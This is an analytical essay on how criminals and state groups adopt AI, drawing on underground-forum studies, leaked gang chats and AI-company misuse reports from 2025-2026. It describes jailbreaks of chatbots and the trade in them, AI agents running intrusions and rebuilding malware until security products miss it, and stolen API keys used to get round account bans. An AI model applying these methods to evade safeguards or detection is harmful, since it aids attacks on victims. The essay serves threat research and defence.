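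Government agencies are weakest at giving individuals a reason to invent. A salaried official may gain little from a brilliant method and may lose their career if one fails publicly. Agencies rely on promotion, duty and interesting work to make up for this. EternalBlue shows that these can be enough to produce a first-rate tool, though too few such tools become public to know how often this happens.

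Contractors have a financial reason to deliver, but what they deliver depends on how the state pays. In February 2024, somebody published hundreds of internal documents from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In them, employees complained about low pay and managers worried about winning the next contract. US prosecutors alleged in 2025 that i-Soon charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes it broke in without a commission and then looked for an agency to buy the data.

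Suppose a new method costs $500,000 to develop. At those prices, i-Soon would need to sell between seven and 50 inboxes to recover the money, even if the break-ins cost nothing. A company with thin margins has good reason to keep sending familiar malware to more people. It will explore methods that make break-ins cheaper, which could include many uses of AI, but it has little reason to look for a rare flaw.

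Spyware vendors are paid differently. A customer who wants to read a particular person's phone will pay a lot for a method that works on a fully updated device, and the vendor can sell the same method to several governments. The vendor therefore hires or buys the skill and keeps much of the value. Google's figures are consistent with this, although they don't show which methods the vendors discovered and which they bought.

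In-house agencies probably have the advantage when a method is valuable but hard to price, or when selling it would expose it. Vendors do better when many customers want the same thing and can easily tell whether it works. A contractor paid per inbox has both the skill and the incentive only for small improvements.

Charrier and colleagues suspect that Chinese espionage groups increasingly share exploits, because several groups now use the same flaw soon after it becomes public. If so, the state needs only one inventive group or contractor, and the others don't need to do their own research.

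### Failed experiments

All of these histories start from a method that somebody noticed, usually because it worked. Suppose closed groups try 50 new methods and affiliates try 500, and each has ten successes. Affiliates have explored ten times as much, and each attempt by a closed group was ten times as likely to succeed, but a historian who can see only the successes will conclude that the two are equally inventive. A forecast needs the number of attempts and the success rate, and the record doesn't include them.

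An organisation can have everything the hypothesis asks for and still fail. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to kill large numbers of people, had plenty of money and recruited trained scientists. Its attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s killed nobody. It did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the large factory it built to make sarin never worked properly. The scientists had relevant degrees but lacked experience of producing and using weapons. People know about these failures mainly because the cult later committed mass murder, which led to a huge investigation.

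Criminal groups seldom leave such a record, so the October 2026 leak from Silent Ransom, an extortion gang that sends impostors into law firms, is especially useful. The archive covers about 13 months and contains brainstorming and abandoned plans alongside real extortion (Martin, 2026, *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*). Members discussed getting past reception with a pizza delivery, wearing masks modelled on real lawyers and recording an office through smart glasses. Nothing in the archive shows that any of these ideas worked.

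Even the method that did work failed often. The gang recruited its impostors through Telegram advertisements, and its apparent leader estimated that only one in ten proved usable. Some took the money and disappeared, and others lost their nerve at the entrance. The group could tolerate these failures because a single success could bring in so much money. According to its records, one settlement was worth $6 million and the total was about $200 million. Chainalysis linked some of the payments to known extortions but couldn't confirm the total.

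Silent Ransom's specialists also worked closely together, with social engineers and technical attackers working on the same target at the same time, according to Palmer (2026) in *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings*, which calls the gang Luna Moth. This fits the hypothesis well, but investigators already knew the group for its unusual methods and large ransoms. A gang that tried just as many ideas and earned nothing from them would probably have broken up before anyone thought its messages worth leaking.

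## What attackers say about AI on underground forums

Leaked chats come mostly from gangs that made a lot of money. Underground forums, where people discuss crime and sell each other tools and services, also show the experiments of people who made very little. Two research teams have searched these forums for evidence of AI use. Both found that criminals mostly used ordinary chatbots rather than ones made for criminals, and that AI helped more with fraud than with hacking.

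### Two samples of forum talk

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Their keywords matched 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Some of these threads had little to do with AI, because the keywords included "model" and "prompt". Software that groups similar texts found 122 topics among the threads, 11 of them about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month, although the software left many threads unsorted.

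Hughes and colleagues then selected 3,203 threads for close reading. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding with AI. The threads the model picked were longer and more detailed, but they would have been misleading on their own because they missed uses of AI that were more common and turned up in the other samples.

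Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, used a much smaller sample that included more selective forums. They worked with Flare Systems, which monitors about 170 forums, and its AI search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The researchers kept 163 conversations, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. They judged that 31.9% of the conversations showed a high level of technical expertise and 39.9% a low one.

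| | Hughes and colleagues | Dupont and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2022 to December 2025, with a later sample to July 2026 | January to July 2025 |
| Forums | Open to anyone, including some devoted to search spam or cheating in games | 21, including some that vet or invite their members |
| Threads found | 97,895 | 12,707 |
| Threads read closely | 3,203 | 163 |
| Left out | Closed groups and private chats | AI-generated sexual images, automated cryptocurrency trading and lists of free tools |
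| Most useful for learning | What ordinary members do with AI | What skilled members build, sell and doubt |

Both studies count conversations, so neither can show how many criminals use AI. A single seller can start ten threads, and many satisfied users may never start one. Dupont and colleagues point out that some posters may be security analysts posing as criminals. The two samples may also overlap, since Hughes and colleagues don't name their forums.

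### Who gets something out of AI

Many beginners asked for free access to "dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these products taught anyone to hack or helped beginners build working tools.

Beginners could already download ready-made scripts, so they didn't need a chatbot to write one. If a chatbot's script failed, they usually didn't know enough to find the mistake. Many also came to the forums for company and a place in the hacker community, which a chatbot couldn't give them.

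AI saved time for forum members who could already program. One member tried ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked immediately. Most of these stories came from members' day jobs and hobbies, and even the criminal ones mostly concerned ordinary programming. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw or to make remote-control malware harder to detect. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, another mocked the post, saying security analysts would be delighted to face such opponents.

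Adoption was clearest among people who already ran low-profit automated schemes. Some of them fill websites with text, push the sites up Google's search results and collect advertising money. From 2024 they complained of falling income, partly because Google had begun to answer searches with AI summaries. They responded by using language models to produce more pages. One forum member suggested copying a list of local doctors and having a model turn each entry into sentences, which would give a site hundreds of pages.

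Suppose a spammer has 20 websites that each earn $10 a month. If the income per site falls to $4, the spammer needs 50 sites to earn the same $200. AI can make the 30 extra sites affordable, but if every spammer adds sites, the income from each will fall again. Hughes and colleagues saw this kind of saturation in several schemes, along with a surprising amount of manual work to stop platforms from detecting automated content.

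Romance fraudsters used AI to write messages, make pictures and imitate voices. One forum member claimed to answer messages with a voice cloned in real time and, rarely, to hold video calls with a false face. Others warned that victims could easily recognise automated conversations. Some fraudsters believed they were losing victims to companion chatbots. Some moved to fewer, more personal conversations, which they could charge more for.

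Up to the end of 2025, almost nobody discussed using AI agents to run the logistics of crime. Hughes and colleagues found no market for agents that would set up servers, manage networks of hijacked computers or turn stolen assets into cash, although they consider such dull administrative work a major obstacle to expanding a criminal business. Ordinary management tools could already automate much of this work, which may have left agents with less to add.

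### What criminals sell each other

Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 of their threads, but only six came up more than twice. Experienced members often dismissed such products as scams, or as ordinary chatbots with a prompt that bypassed the safeguards. Hughes and colleagues report that the apparent developers of one well-known product eventually admitted as much. They also cite an earlier study of 212 such services, which relied on only eight underlying ones.

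Advertisements for custom work look more serious. On Exploit.in, one of the more selective forums, a seller advertised an AI system that phones victims, talks like a real person and can pass the call to a human fraudster. The seller offered to adapt it to each customer's operation. On another forum, someone offered $120 an hour for help in choosing and installing a private model, with a third party holding the money. These advertisements are evidence that people expected to buy and sell such work, but not that the results were any good.

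The threads also show obstacles economists would expect. One member warned that the seller of an expensive calling tool could secretly have every stolen password sent to himself. Someone who wanted software for creating Twitter accounts in bulk insisted on owning the code and banned its resale. Those terms would keep the tool from competitors but make one buyer pay the whole cost of developing it.

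Other inventors were willing to give their work away. One was building an AI system for fraudulent phone calls, planned to release it for free, and asked other members how to make it respond faster. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that forum users shared scripts for building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal AI, which limits how much sellers can charge.

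Many criminals would rather abuse an existing product than build one. ReliaQuest, a security company, explains that an effective offensive tool is expensive to build and still unreliable, partly because criminals face the same model fees and errors as everyone else. Stolen or resold accounts reduce the fees. In Dupont and colleagues' sample, one seller asked $80 for an account with a Google AI subscription that normally cost $250 a month.

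### What safeguards do

Much of the forum talk is about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Hughes and colleagues found that members had some success with this in the early period. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, since the developer can't change a copy already downloaded, but these were slower and generally much less capable.

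Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards create useful friction even though people can get around them. If it takes ten hours to find a jailbreak that works for a week, someone who would save only five hours with it won't bother. But a supplier with 20 customers could do the work once, which comes to half an hour per customer. Safeguards should therefore discourage beginners more than organised suppliers, and may even give those suppliers something to sell.

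The trade in fake nude images fits this pattern. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a single image and $75 for 90, which suggests that many buyers couldn't easily make the images themselves. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking such prices as a rough measure of how well safeguards work, but prices can also fall because image models have become cheaper to run.

Safeguards can do much less about requests that look innocent. A fraudster who wants help with a website or a broken script doesn't need a jailbreak, and much of the useful coding that forum members described was of this kind. Surveillance may deter this work more than safeguards do. In Dupont and colleagues' sample, experienced members agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and told others to remove confidential details from their prompts.

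### How far adoption had gone by 2025

Dupont and colleagues interpreted their results using a theory that the American sociologist Everett Rogers developed in the early 1960s. Rogers described how people hear about an innovation, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, put it to use and then keep or abandon it. They are more likely to adopt one that is clearly better than what they have, suits their needs and is easy to understand. It also helps if they can try it easily and see how it works for others.

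A criminal can try a chatbot for free but can't easily see whether someone else's AI fraud made money, and the people most eager to describe their results are often selling something.

Rogers also divided adopters by how early they start. The first 2.5% are innovators, followed by early adopters (13.5%), an early majority (34%), a late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). If few people adopt at first, many in the middle and few at the end, the running total forms an S-shaped curve. Rogers's innovators are the first to use something new, but they may not have invented it.

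Dupont and colleagues used this scheme to place criminal AI at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, with a small core of innovators who had not yet reached a critical mass. This is plausible, but their data can't establish how far along the curve adoption was. If 10,000 criminals will eventually use AI, the innovators are the first 250 of them, and a sample of 163 conversations can't show whether 250 or 2,500 had already started.

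The more original part of their analysis is about what slows adoption. Rogers's followers usually studied how to spread useful things such as farming methods. Criminals also face opponents who want an innovation to fail, so Dupont and colleagues add "change retardants", such as false rumours, fear of arrest and well-publicised failures. They suggest that police could flood forums with bogus AI products to make criminals distrust the real ones. This would deliberately worsen the fraud among criminals that Herley and Florêncio described.

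Hughes and colleagues instead compared their evidence with two imagined futures. In one, the Stand-Alone Complex, a name from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents take over so much of a gang's work that one person can replace the gang. That person might still buy the whole system, which Hughes and colleagues call a "crime-gang-in-a-box", from a criminal supplier. Many specialists would then lose their work, but the supplier would become more important.

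In Vibercrime, AI makes coding and administration easier but doesn't change how the business is structured. The name comes from "vibe coding", describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it. Skilled programmers become somewhat more productive and can work for several gangs at once. Beginners release many poor products that they don't understand and can't maintain.

Hughes and colleagues found elements of both Vibercrime and the Stand-Alone Complex on the forums, but in a much more mundane form than either name suggests. Coding assistants were becoming a normal tool for people with some skill, as Vibercrime predicts, but the expected rush of capable beginners had not come. They saw only faint signs of the Stand-Alone Complex, among spammers who run large numbers of bots and websites and constantly adapt them to evade the platforms' detection systems. Even these spammers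 were extending methods they had used before ChatGPT.

The two futures are hard to tell apart because Vibercrime could also greatly reduce the staff that a criminal business needs. A lone fraudster who builds a working business with a coding assistant could fit either. Who owns the business and who does the work would be better evidence than how many people it employs.

A workshop on the economics of information security accepted an earlier version of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* after peer review. That version concluded that even talk of Vibercrime might overstate the disruption so far. In the revised version, Hughes and colleagues instead describe AI as intensifying the existing trade in criminal services without breaking it up.

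### What changed in 2026

Dupont and colleagues' data end in July 2025, so they don't cover the agents that became available in 2026. Hughes and colleagues extended their own search to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. They found that from January, forum members began to adopt Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale. Most still used it for the ordinary software that a criminal business needs, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it.

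This sample is weaker than the earlier one. A language model selected 548 of the 575 threads for discussing AI coding, so it isn't surprising that most of them showed people coding with AI. Hughes and colleagues had themselves warned against relying on such a selection. But their separate keyword count shows a rapid rise in threads mentioning Claude in early 2026, which makes the main finding more believable.

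Members also began to discuss agents, mainly for routine administration and running bots. They often complained that they had finished a project with AI's help but couldn't make money from it. Others reported that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. The University of Edinburgh summarised the study under the title *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which no longer describes its findings well. By mid-2026, AI coding was common on the forums but seldom seemed to earn members much money.

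Security companies have looked at the same period. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes criminals using AI to speed up routine tasks such as writing phishing messages, but showing less interest than expected in fully autonomous hacking. Sophos (2026) found that AI was making familiar attacks faster, and found some, but limited, evidence of entirely new types. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) lists attack automation, jailbreaks and uncensored models among the main subjects of more than 7,400 posts from forums and Telegram channels.

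Others see a fast-growing market. Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). In October, the security company Bitsight reported that criminals were selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen access keys to AI models. It also found 67% more talk about AI agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*).

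The autonomous tool is the clearest sign so far that a market for agents may be forming, and stolen keys would remove one of the costs that ReliaQuest describes. But a product can be on sale for months without working or finding many buyers, and a 67% increase in talk means little if we don't know how much there was before. Security companies also earn money by protecting customers from these threats. The reports agree that criminals used AI much more widely in 2026, and disagree mainly about how much work the criminals had handed over to it.

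### How the findings fit the economic theories

The case of the search spammers gives some support to the view that criminals innovate when their profits fall. They adopted AI after Google's changes had cut their income and threatened anyone who kept to the old methods. The gain from innovating may not last, however. Among the spammers, nobody could keep the advantage for long because every competitor could buy the same chatbot.

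The disappointed programmers of 2026 lacked what Teece calls complementary assets. AI lowered the cost of their projects but didn't give them customers or a steady supply of victims.

Arrow's replacement effect has a counterpart among workers. Palmer (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* that some criminals feared AI would take business from people who write malware by hand. People who write malware have the skill to test AI but also a reason to understate what it can do. One experienced programmer in Dupont and colleagues' sample criticised AI's code, then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". Sellers of AI tools have the opposite bias, so neither group's opinion is a good measure of what the tools can do.

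The evidence on divided labour is mixed, because AI lets some people do without a programmer but has also created a new kind of specialist. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with people who can use AI for others. Recruiters who used to look for coders and social engineers now also advertise for prompt engineers. If AI were already making many criminals self-sufficient, they would have less reason to hire such people. But an advertisement may attract nobody suitable, and the forums seldom show how these partnerships turn out.

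The theory of user innovation fits the evidence on what people use AI for. Fraudsters and spammers mostly applied AI to tasks they already did, and the sellers of dark AI packaged jailbreaks that other people already knew. Forum members described jailbreaking as a kind of social engineering, since it works by talking a model into something step by step. An experienced fraudster may therefore be good at jailbreaking without knowing much about AI.

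The theory explains sharing less well. Hughes and colleagues expected members to develop prompts for criminal work together, as communities of AI artists do, but found very little of this. Members did share jailbreaks, which soon stopped working, and tips for moneymaking schemes that were already crowded. They may have given away only methods with little value left, but the evidence would look much the same if nobody had better ones.

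Both studies are consistent with the hypothesis that a new use needs an attacker with both the incentive and the skill to develop it. A spammer keeps all the income from an extra website and can make one with an ordinary chatbot, so they don't need a deal with a programmer. The rival view explains the findings equally well, because language models were good at producing text long before they were good at hacking. Neither study compares uses that are equally difficult but divide the profit differently, so neither can show which view is right.

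### Whether silence means that nothing works

Attackers with the best methods have reason to keep quiet about them, and both research teams accept that their forum data may miss these people.

Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful method would leave traces on the forums anyway. Successful methods there have usually led to a secondary market in tools, tutorials and customer support. People who could prove that AI made them better hackers would also gain status and customers by saying so. Members discussed AI at length in search spam and romance fraud, where it did help. The lack of similar discussion about hacking is therefore evidence that AI had not transformed it.

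The strength of this argument depends on how many people use the method. Suppose a researcher thinks, before looking at any forum, that there is a 50% chance hackers have a valuable new AI method. If the method is widely used, the chance of seeing a market for it might be 80%. If there is no such method, the chance might still be 10%, because scammers advertise tools that don't work. When the researcher finds no market, the probability of a widely used method falls from 50% to about 18%. But if any such method would be confined to a few closed gangs, the chance of seeing a market for it might be just 15%, and finding none lowers the probability only to about 49%.

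AI may also make the secondary market less necessary. Hughes and colleagues describe forum members who asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a person. Others told them to use the agents that lawful companies already offered, and no criminal market developed. In such cases, criminals can adopt a new use without buying a criminal product. As commercial agents improve, the lack of a criminal market will be weaker evidence that criminals haven't adopted a use.

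A lack of discussion can even be a sign of success. Threads about automated article writing were most common soon after ChatGPT appeared, then steadily declined. Hughes and colleagues think the methods had matured and people no longer needed advice. Unlike hacking, though, automated article writing drew an early burst of questions and shared results. Hacking could lack that burst because its pioneers worked in private from the start, or because the conversation had moved to Telegram or Discord, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge it may have.

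Black Basta's automated search for victims' contact details shows that private use of AI occurred during the study period. But it only modestly improved an existing task, much like the uses that forum members described openly. One leak can't show whether other gangs were hiding something more ambitious.

Better evidence on private use has begun to appear. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Cisco Talos researchers collected from attackers' own computers, where the attackers had been running coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. Such logs can include people who never discuss AI on a forum, but they leave out attackers who keep their computers hidden from investigators.

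## What AI companies and security teams have caught attackers doing

When attackers use a commercial AI model, the company that runs it can often see what they ask for and what the model does. These records show the attackers' work more directly than forum posts or a gang's internal chats do. But AI companies choose which cases to publish, and they rarely learn how much money an attack made.

### Eight cases from 2025 and 2026

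In August 2025, Anthropic described a lone extortionist who had used its model Claude to break into networks, decide which data to steal and write ransom demands. The extortionist targeted 17 organisations in a month and sometimes demanded more than $500,000, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards*. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a suspected Chinese state group had used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

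Five more cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In the remaining case, which Google investigated, a suspected profit-seeking attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and used AI agents to collect thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

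| Case | Type of actor | Prior skill | Who kept the gain | Stages one actor covered | What was new | Did others copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Lone criminal | Unclear | The extortionist | Break-in to ransom demand | An AI agent helped at every stage | Similar methods followed, with no known link |
| Espionage, 2025 | Suspected Chinese state group | Probably high | A state | Most of the intrusion | Agents worked with little supervision | Many attackers used the same approach by 2026 |
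| Espionage in Ukraine and Europe | Russian state-linked group | High | A state | All | Agents rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Not known |
| ShinyHunters data thefts | Criminal affiliates | Mixed | The affiliates, in unknown shares | Stolen passwords to extortion and sale | Speed and number of victims | Others also ran attacks on stolen AI accounts |
| Exploit research in Changsha | Small team, including students | Trained | Not known | Research to break-ins | Agents searched for software flaws day and night | Several groups built similar systems |
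| Attacks on European parties | Lone hacktivist | Unclear | Nobody: the aim was political | All, including publication | One person ran the whole campaign | Not known |
| Six-hour credential theft | Suspected profit-seeker | Unclear | Probably the attacker | Break-in to theft | The attacker assembled the AI system during the campaign | Not known |
| Fake dating profiles | Chinese app studio | Commercial software development | The studio | Nearly all, with hired people for video calls | Thousands of AI personas | It enlarged on a 2025 scheme |

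These cases fit the pattern the hypothesis predicts. In most of them, the person or organisation that built the AI system could also keep what the attack produced. None involves a broker who sold access for a flat price, or a programmer on a fixed wage who came up with the idea alone.

But AI companies might see the same pattern even if the hypothesis were wrong. An attacker who does everything through one account leaves a record of the whole crime, while a specialist who asks for help with one script looks like any other programmer. Suppose specialists find 90 new uses for AI and integrated actors find 10. If a company notices 5% of the specialists' uses and half of the integrated actors' uses, it will see an average of 4.5 from specialists and 5 from integrated actors. Integrated actors would then account for more than half of the known cases, even though they found only a tenth of the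 uses.

### How much skill the attackers already had

Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its Russian case is poor evidence for this, because the company links the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group.

The Changsha team weren't beginners either. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a school of computing and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. The team targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* makes the case sound more surprising by crediting this research to "two Chinese undergraduates", whereas Anthropic describes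 a larger group.

Nobody has shown who, if anyone, paid the team. A student who hopes to work in offensive security might build such a system partly to impress an employer, and would then have a reason to invent even without a share of the proceeds.

The hacktivist is better evidence for Anthropic's claim. This French-speaking attacker targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics in the spring of 2026 and broke into at least 14. Working with Claude, the attacker developed a way to exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would have required a team a year earlier.

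But Anthropic doesn't say what the hacktivist could do before using Claude. Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what they would achieve without it. An experienced programmer who saved six months of work and a beginner who could break into websites for the first time might leave very similar logs.

Some of the people Anthropic connects with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, clearly relied on AI for knowledge they lacked. They often gave the model a general goal and let it work out how the victim's network was arranged. One of them left a server address and several passwords exposed, which suggests that this person was not an expert.

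A larger sample suggests that the skills useful to attackers are changing. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Orchestration means getting AI to carry out and coordinate many steps of an operation. The most common use was writing attack tools, found in 67.3% of the accounts (about 560), according to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

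Orchestration is still a skill, but it resembles managing staff more than programming. If Anthropic is right, this matters for the hypothesis because the people who organise an attack are often the ones who keep most of the money. The people with the strongest incentive should therefore have the necessary skill more often than they did when the scarce skill was writing code.

### Which work the attackers handed over

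None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. Some attackers found new flaws, but the break-ins mostly relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive messages. The operations differed from earlier ones in who did the work and how long it took.

The Russian group, for example, automated the malware testing that Conti had paid people to do. The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The theory of user innovation would predict this, since the attackers improved a tedious task they already understood. The automation also lets them use an expensive tool for longer. Ransomware platforms are likely to want a similar system too, because they could spread its cost over all their affiliates.

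AI mainly saved time for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. One attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. That attacker then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

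People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned them into money, which limits the value of faster theft. Someone who steals from 200 companies in a weekend still has to decide which to threaten, and Cl0p had trouble with a similar backlog after the MOVEit attack. Anthropic also warns against equating autonomy with harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

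Google's six-hour case shows how little time exploration can take. The attacker assembled the system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, and the system then fixed its own technical problems. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the planning and building took place within the six hours. Google described the change as a move from software that passively collects passwords to "offensive agentic harvesting", according to SecurityBrief.

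If an experiment takes an afternoon, the replacement effect hardly matters, because even a small gain makes it worthwhile. But the attacker had ready-made playbooks for the scanning and the theft, and the six hours may not include the time somebody spent learning what to put in them. The attacker also still has to sell or use the stolen credentials to make a profit.

### Attackers who borrow from security testers

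Penetration testers have built frameworks in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a client's systems, and many of these frameworks are free to download. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a suspected Chinese-linked group that had used two of them, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Anthropic found that the hacktivist and a Russian-speaking extortion group had used public frameworks such as PentAGI.

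Criminal vendors also build on other people's tools. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as an independent AI model for criminals, relied on jailbroken commercial models and open-source software. The open-source software included Hexstrike, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

It isn't clear who the innovator is in these cases. The developers of Hexstrike and Strix did most of the inventing, for lawful purposes. The Chinese-linked group contributed less. It connected Hexstrike to a separate memory system so that the agent could keep track of what it had found about the target, and it used the tools against organisations that hadn't agreed to a test. The sellers of Xanthorox seem to have contributed mainly branding.

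Von Hippel's theory fits the testers better than it fits the criminals. Testers use attack methods every day, know which parts are slow, and can build something better for themselves. They can also publish the result under their own names, which most criminals can't do safely.

Free frameworks also remove many of the obstacles that keep criminals from buying inventions from each other. An attacker can try the tool before relying on it, doesn't have to trust a seller and can't be forced to pay an inflated price. The affiliate who would gain 42 from an AI workflow won't spend 60 to build it. But if a free framework supplies most of the workflow and adapting it costs 20, the affiliate makes a net gain of 22. The framework's author earns nothing from the crime and didn't need that income as a reason to build it.

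This supports the rival view, at least for public tools. If lawful developers do the difficult development work and release the tool for free, the way a gang divides its profits affects only who bothers to adapt it. The hypothesis may still hold for uses that lawful testers have no reason to develop, such as choosing the most damaging document to threaten a victim with.

Google's updates show roughly how quickly attackers took up agents. In February 2026, Google said attackers were beginning to show interest in building agents. By September, the more advanced attackers were starting to adopt workflows run by agents. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised defenders on intruders using ARTEX, another testing framework, and similar tools.

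The newest pattern is attackers using several AI agents that divide the work. In the November edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to these multi-agent frameworks. According to Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, both state and criminal groups were using them to speed up multi-stage intrusions, and one framework had turned software flaws into working attacks on real victims without human help.

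In about nine months, Google went from describing early interest to describing use by states and criminals. Some of this change may be because Google searched harder, but Anthropic saw something similar on its own platform. By September 2026, it had found attackers of every class it investigated using the approach of the 2025 espionage campaign.

Anthropic calls this proliferation, but the later attackers may not have copied the first. The groups in its 2026 hacking cases had no known connection, and anyone who gives a coding agent a long task may arrive at a similar arrangement. Other attackers probably got it from a public framework. Anthropic's own publicity could also have helped spread the idea. At least one critic complained in 2025 that its account of the espionage campaign gave capable hackers a blueprint but gave defenders very little technical evidence.

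### New deals between attackers

Some attackers still needed partners. Google's May 2026 report describes well-known criminal groups that planned a mass attack together using a zero-day exploit. This was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The flaw let an intruder bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google told the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

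The evidence that AI found the flaw is indirect. Google inferred it from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw.

The exploit also required a valid username and password, so whoever had it needed a supply of stolen logins, a complementary asset that criminals already trade. A partnership between criminals with exploits and criminals with logins would be an example of the market connection the hypothesis allows for. However, Google doesn't say who supplied the exploit and who supplied the logins.

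Attackers have also begun to trade access to AI itself. A thief can resell a stolen key to a company's AI account, or use it to run attacks that the company pays for and that look like the company's own activity. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

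Stolen keys also weaken the AI companies' main sanction, closing accounts, because an attacker who is using a customer's account can switch to another stolen key if they have one ready.

The trade has the same fraud problems as older criminal markets, so Herley and Florêncio's ripper tax evidently applies to AI as well as to stolen cards. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their login details to sell to other resellers.

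Another group moved into this market from a different kind of crime. It had broken into hotel-booking and financial companies, and in one case stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 to $2.5 million for it. It then manipulated an AI vendor's automated testing system to get keys to several companies' models, and tried similar methods on roughly 30 AI companies in four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. It had adapted its existing skills to a new need, as lead users often do.

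### Fraud and influence operations

The fake dating profiles show a similar pattern outside hacking. A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages from the fake profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent roughly 2.36 million messages. If a worker could write 60 messages an hour for eight hours a day, the studio would have needed about 350 people to write that many.

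The studio still hired people to do what Claude couldn't. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real workers, who took video calls and followed users on social media to show that a real person was there. Fraudsters on the forums had warned that victims recognise automated conversations, and using real workers was one way to address this.

The studio paid these workers for each message, call and follow, and kept the rest of what users spent. A worker who noticed a way to make users spend more would have had little reason to mention it. The studio also recorded which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine. It therefore had the incentive and technical skill to find new uses for AI, and an overview of work that its employees could see only in pieces.

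The order of events fits the theory of user innovation less well. Anthropic had already found someone in 2025 selling a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. In these two cases, the tool for sale came before the larger operation that built its own. But other fraudsters may have used chatbots to write such messages before either case, without anyone noticing.

Influence operations differ in that customers can't easily tell whether the service works. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that seemed to adopt whichever political position its clients paid for. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but hardly anyone outside the network responded to them.

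A client can count articles much more easily than changed minds. If clients pay for what they can count, a supplier has good reason to use AI to produce more content and little reason to find out what persuades people. A platform aimed at Malaysian voters fits this explanation, since its dashboard let operators choose how many artificial views an account would receive. Anthropic doesn't report how either company's clients paid, so the explanation is only a guess.

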